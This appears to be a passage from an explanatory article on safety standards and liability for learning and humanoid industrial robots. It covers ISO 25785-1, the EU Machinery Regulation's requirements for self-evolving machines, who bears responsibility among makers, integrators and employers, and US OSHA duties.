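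ISO is working on a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It approved the work in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, described the project at a conference and called the schedule fast for a standard (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

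The experts found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, because designs vary in their number of arms and legs, and some have wheels. The standard will therefore cover all industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including four-legged ones. Separate standards exist for industrial robots, service robots and driverless factory trucks. Franklin said humanoids fall on the boundary between industrial and service robots. A factory that wants people to work close to a humanoid before 2028 will have to justify this without a standard written for such robots.

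A standard for stability won't settle what a robot's objective should be. When a humanoid starts to fall, its controller may be able to choose between dropping the part, grabbing the bench and stepping towards the worker. The engineer who writes its objective function has to weigh these options against one another, in addition to covering everything that a fixed arm's objective function has to cover.

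### Who answers for behaviour nobody foresaw

In the example with the heavier tank, a robot maker supplied the planner, an integrator set w to 5.5, and the employer switched to a tank from a different supplier. Together these sent the arm past the worker's head, even though the planner correctly chose the best-scoring route, that value of w was right for the original tank, and changing suppliers is ordinary.

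A large robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that in Europe, integrators are ultimately responsible for certifying the safety of each installation and obtaining its CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU safety, health and environmental requirements. Many customers had not realised this when they bought a "safe" arm. The maker of lightweight arms was trying to have its arms certified before sale so that integrators wouldn't have to do it, but did not say how. Certification before sale probably can't cover the whole application, because the maker doesn't know which part the arm will carry or where the worker will stand.

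The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, addresses machines with what it calls fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic. A robot that changes its weights each time a worker pushes it seems to fit this description. A planner with fixed weights does not seem to, even if the weights are wrong. For such self-evolving machines that are designed to operate with some autonomy, the regulation, as the EU adopted it in 2023, includes these requirements:

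- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on the market, as an intended evolution of its behaviour.
- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- The machine has to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

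The limit on task and movement space works like a safety limit set outside the objective function. It can stop a learning arm from reaching across the aisle, but not from choosing an unpleasant route within its permitted space. The requirement to communicate planned actions comes closer to what workers want, because it concerns whether they can tell what the arm will do next.

The regulation requires an independent body to take part in the assessment if a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person. A manufacturer can avoid this requirement by using conventional equipment to stop the robot and letting the learning software choose only its motion. This arrangement also minimizes the physical harm a bad objective function can do.

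An employer can take on the manufacturer's duties by making what the regulation calls a substantial modification, which is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. A new tank that the manufacturer planned for would not count. New weights in the objective function might count if they bring the arm closer to people and the factory has to add a guard that changes the safety control system. A factory that lets its engineers adjust the weights therefore needs to agree with the supplier beforehand on how much they may change them.

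Foreseeable changes in a robot's behaviour are also the hardest thing for a manufacturer to list. The regulation does not require manufacturers to foresee everything, so a manufacturer could assess a learning robot conscientiously and still miss the scenario in which it behaves badly. An investigator would then have to decide whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that scenario, and the manufacturer's record of tested scenarios would be important evidence.

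In the United States, employers bear the main duty for workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer could argue that a route the planner had never chosen before was not a recognised hazard. The argument would be weaker if workers had already complained that the arm was coming too close.

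ISO standards are voluntary, although countries can adopt them as their own. Franklin pointed out that companies still have to follow them when a customer or regulator asks for certification. An integrator that sells robot cells to a large carmaker may therefore have to meet the carmaker's requirements for a learning robot before any law covers one.
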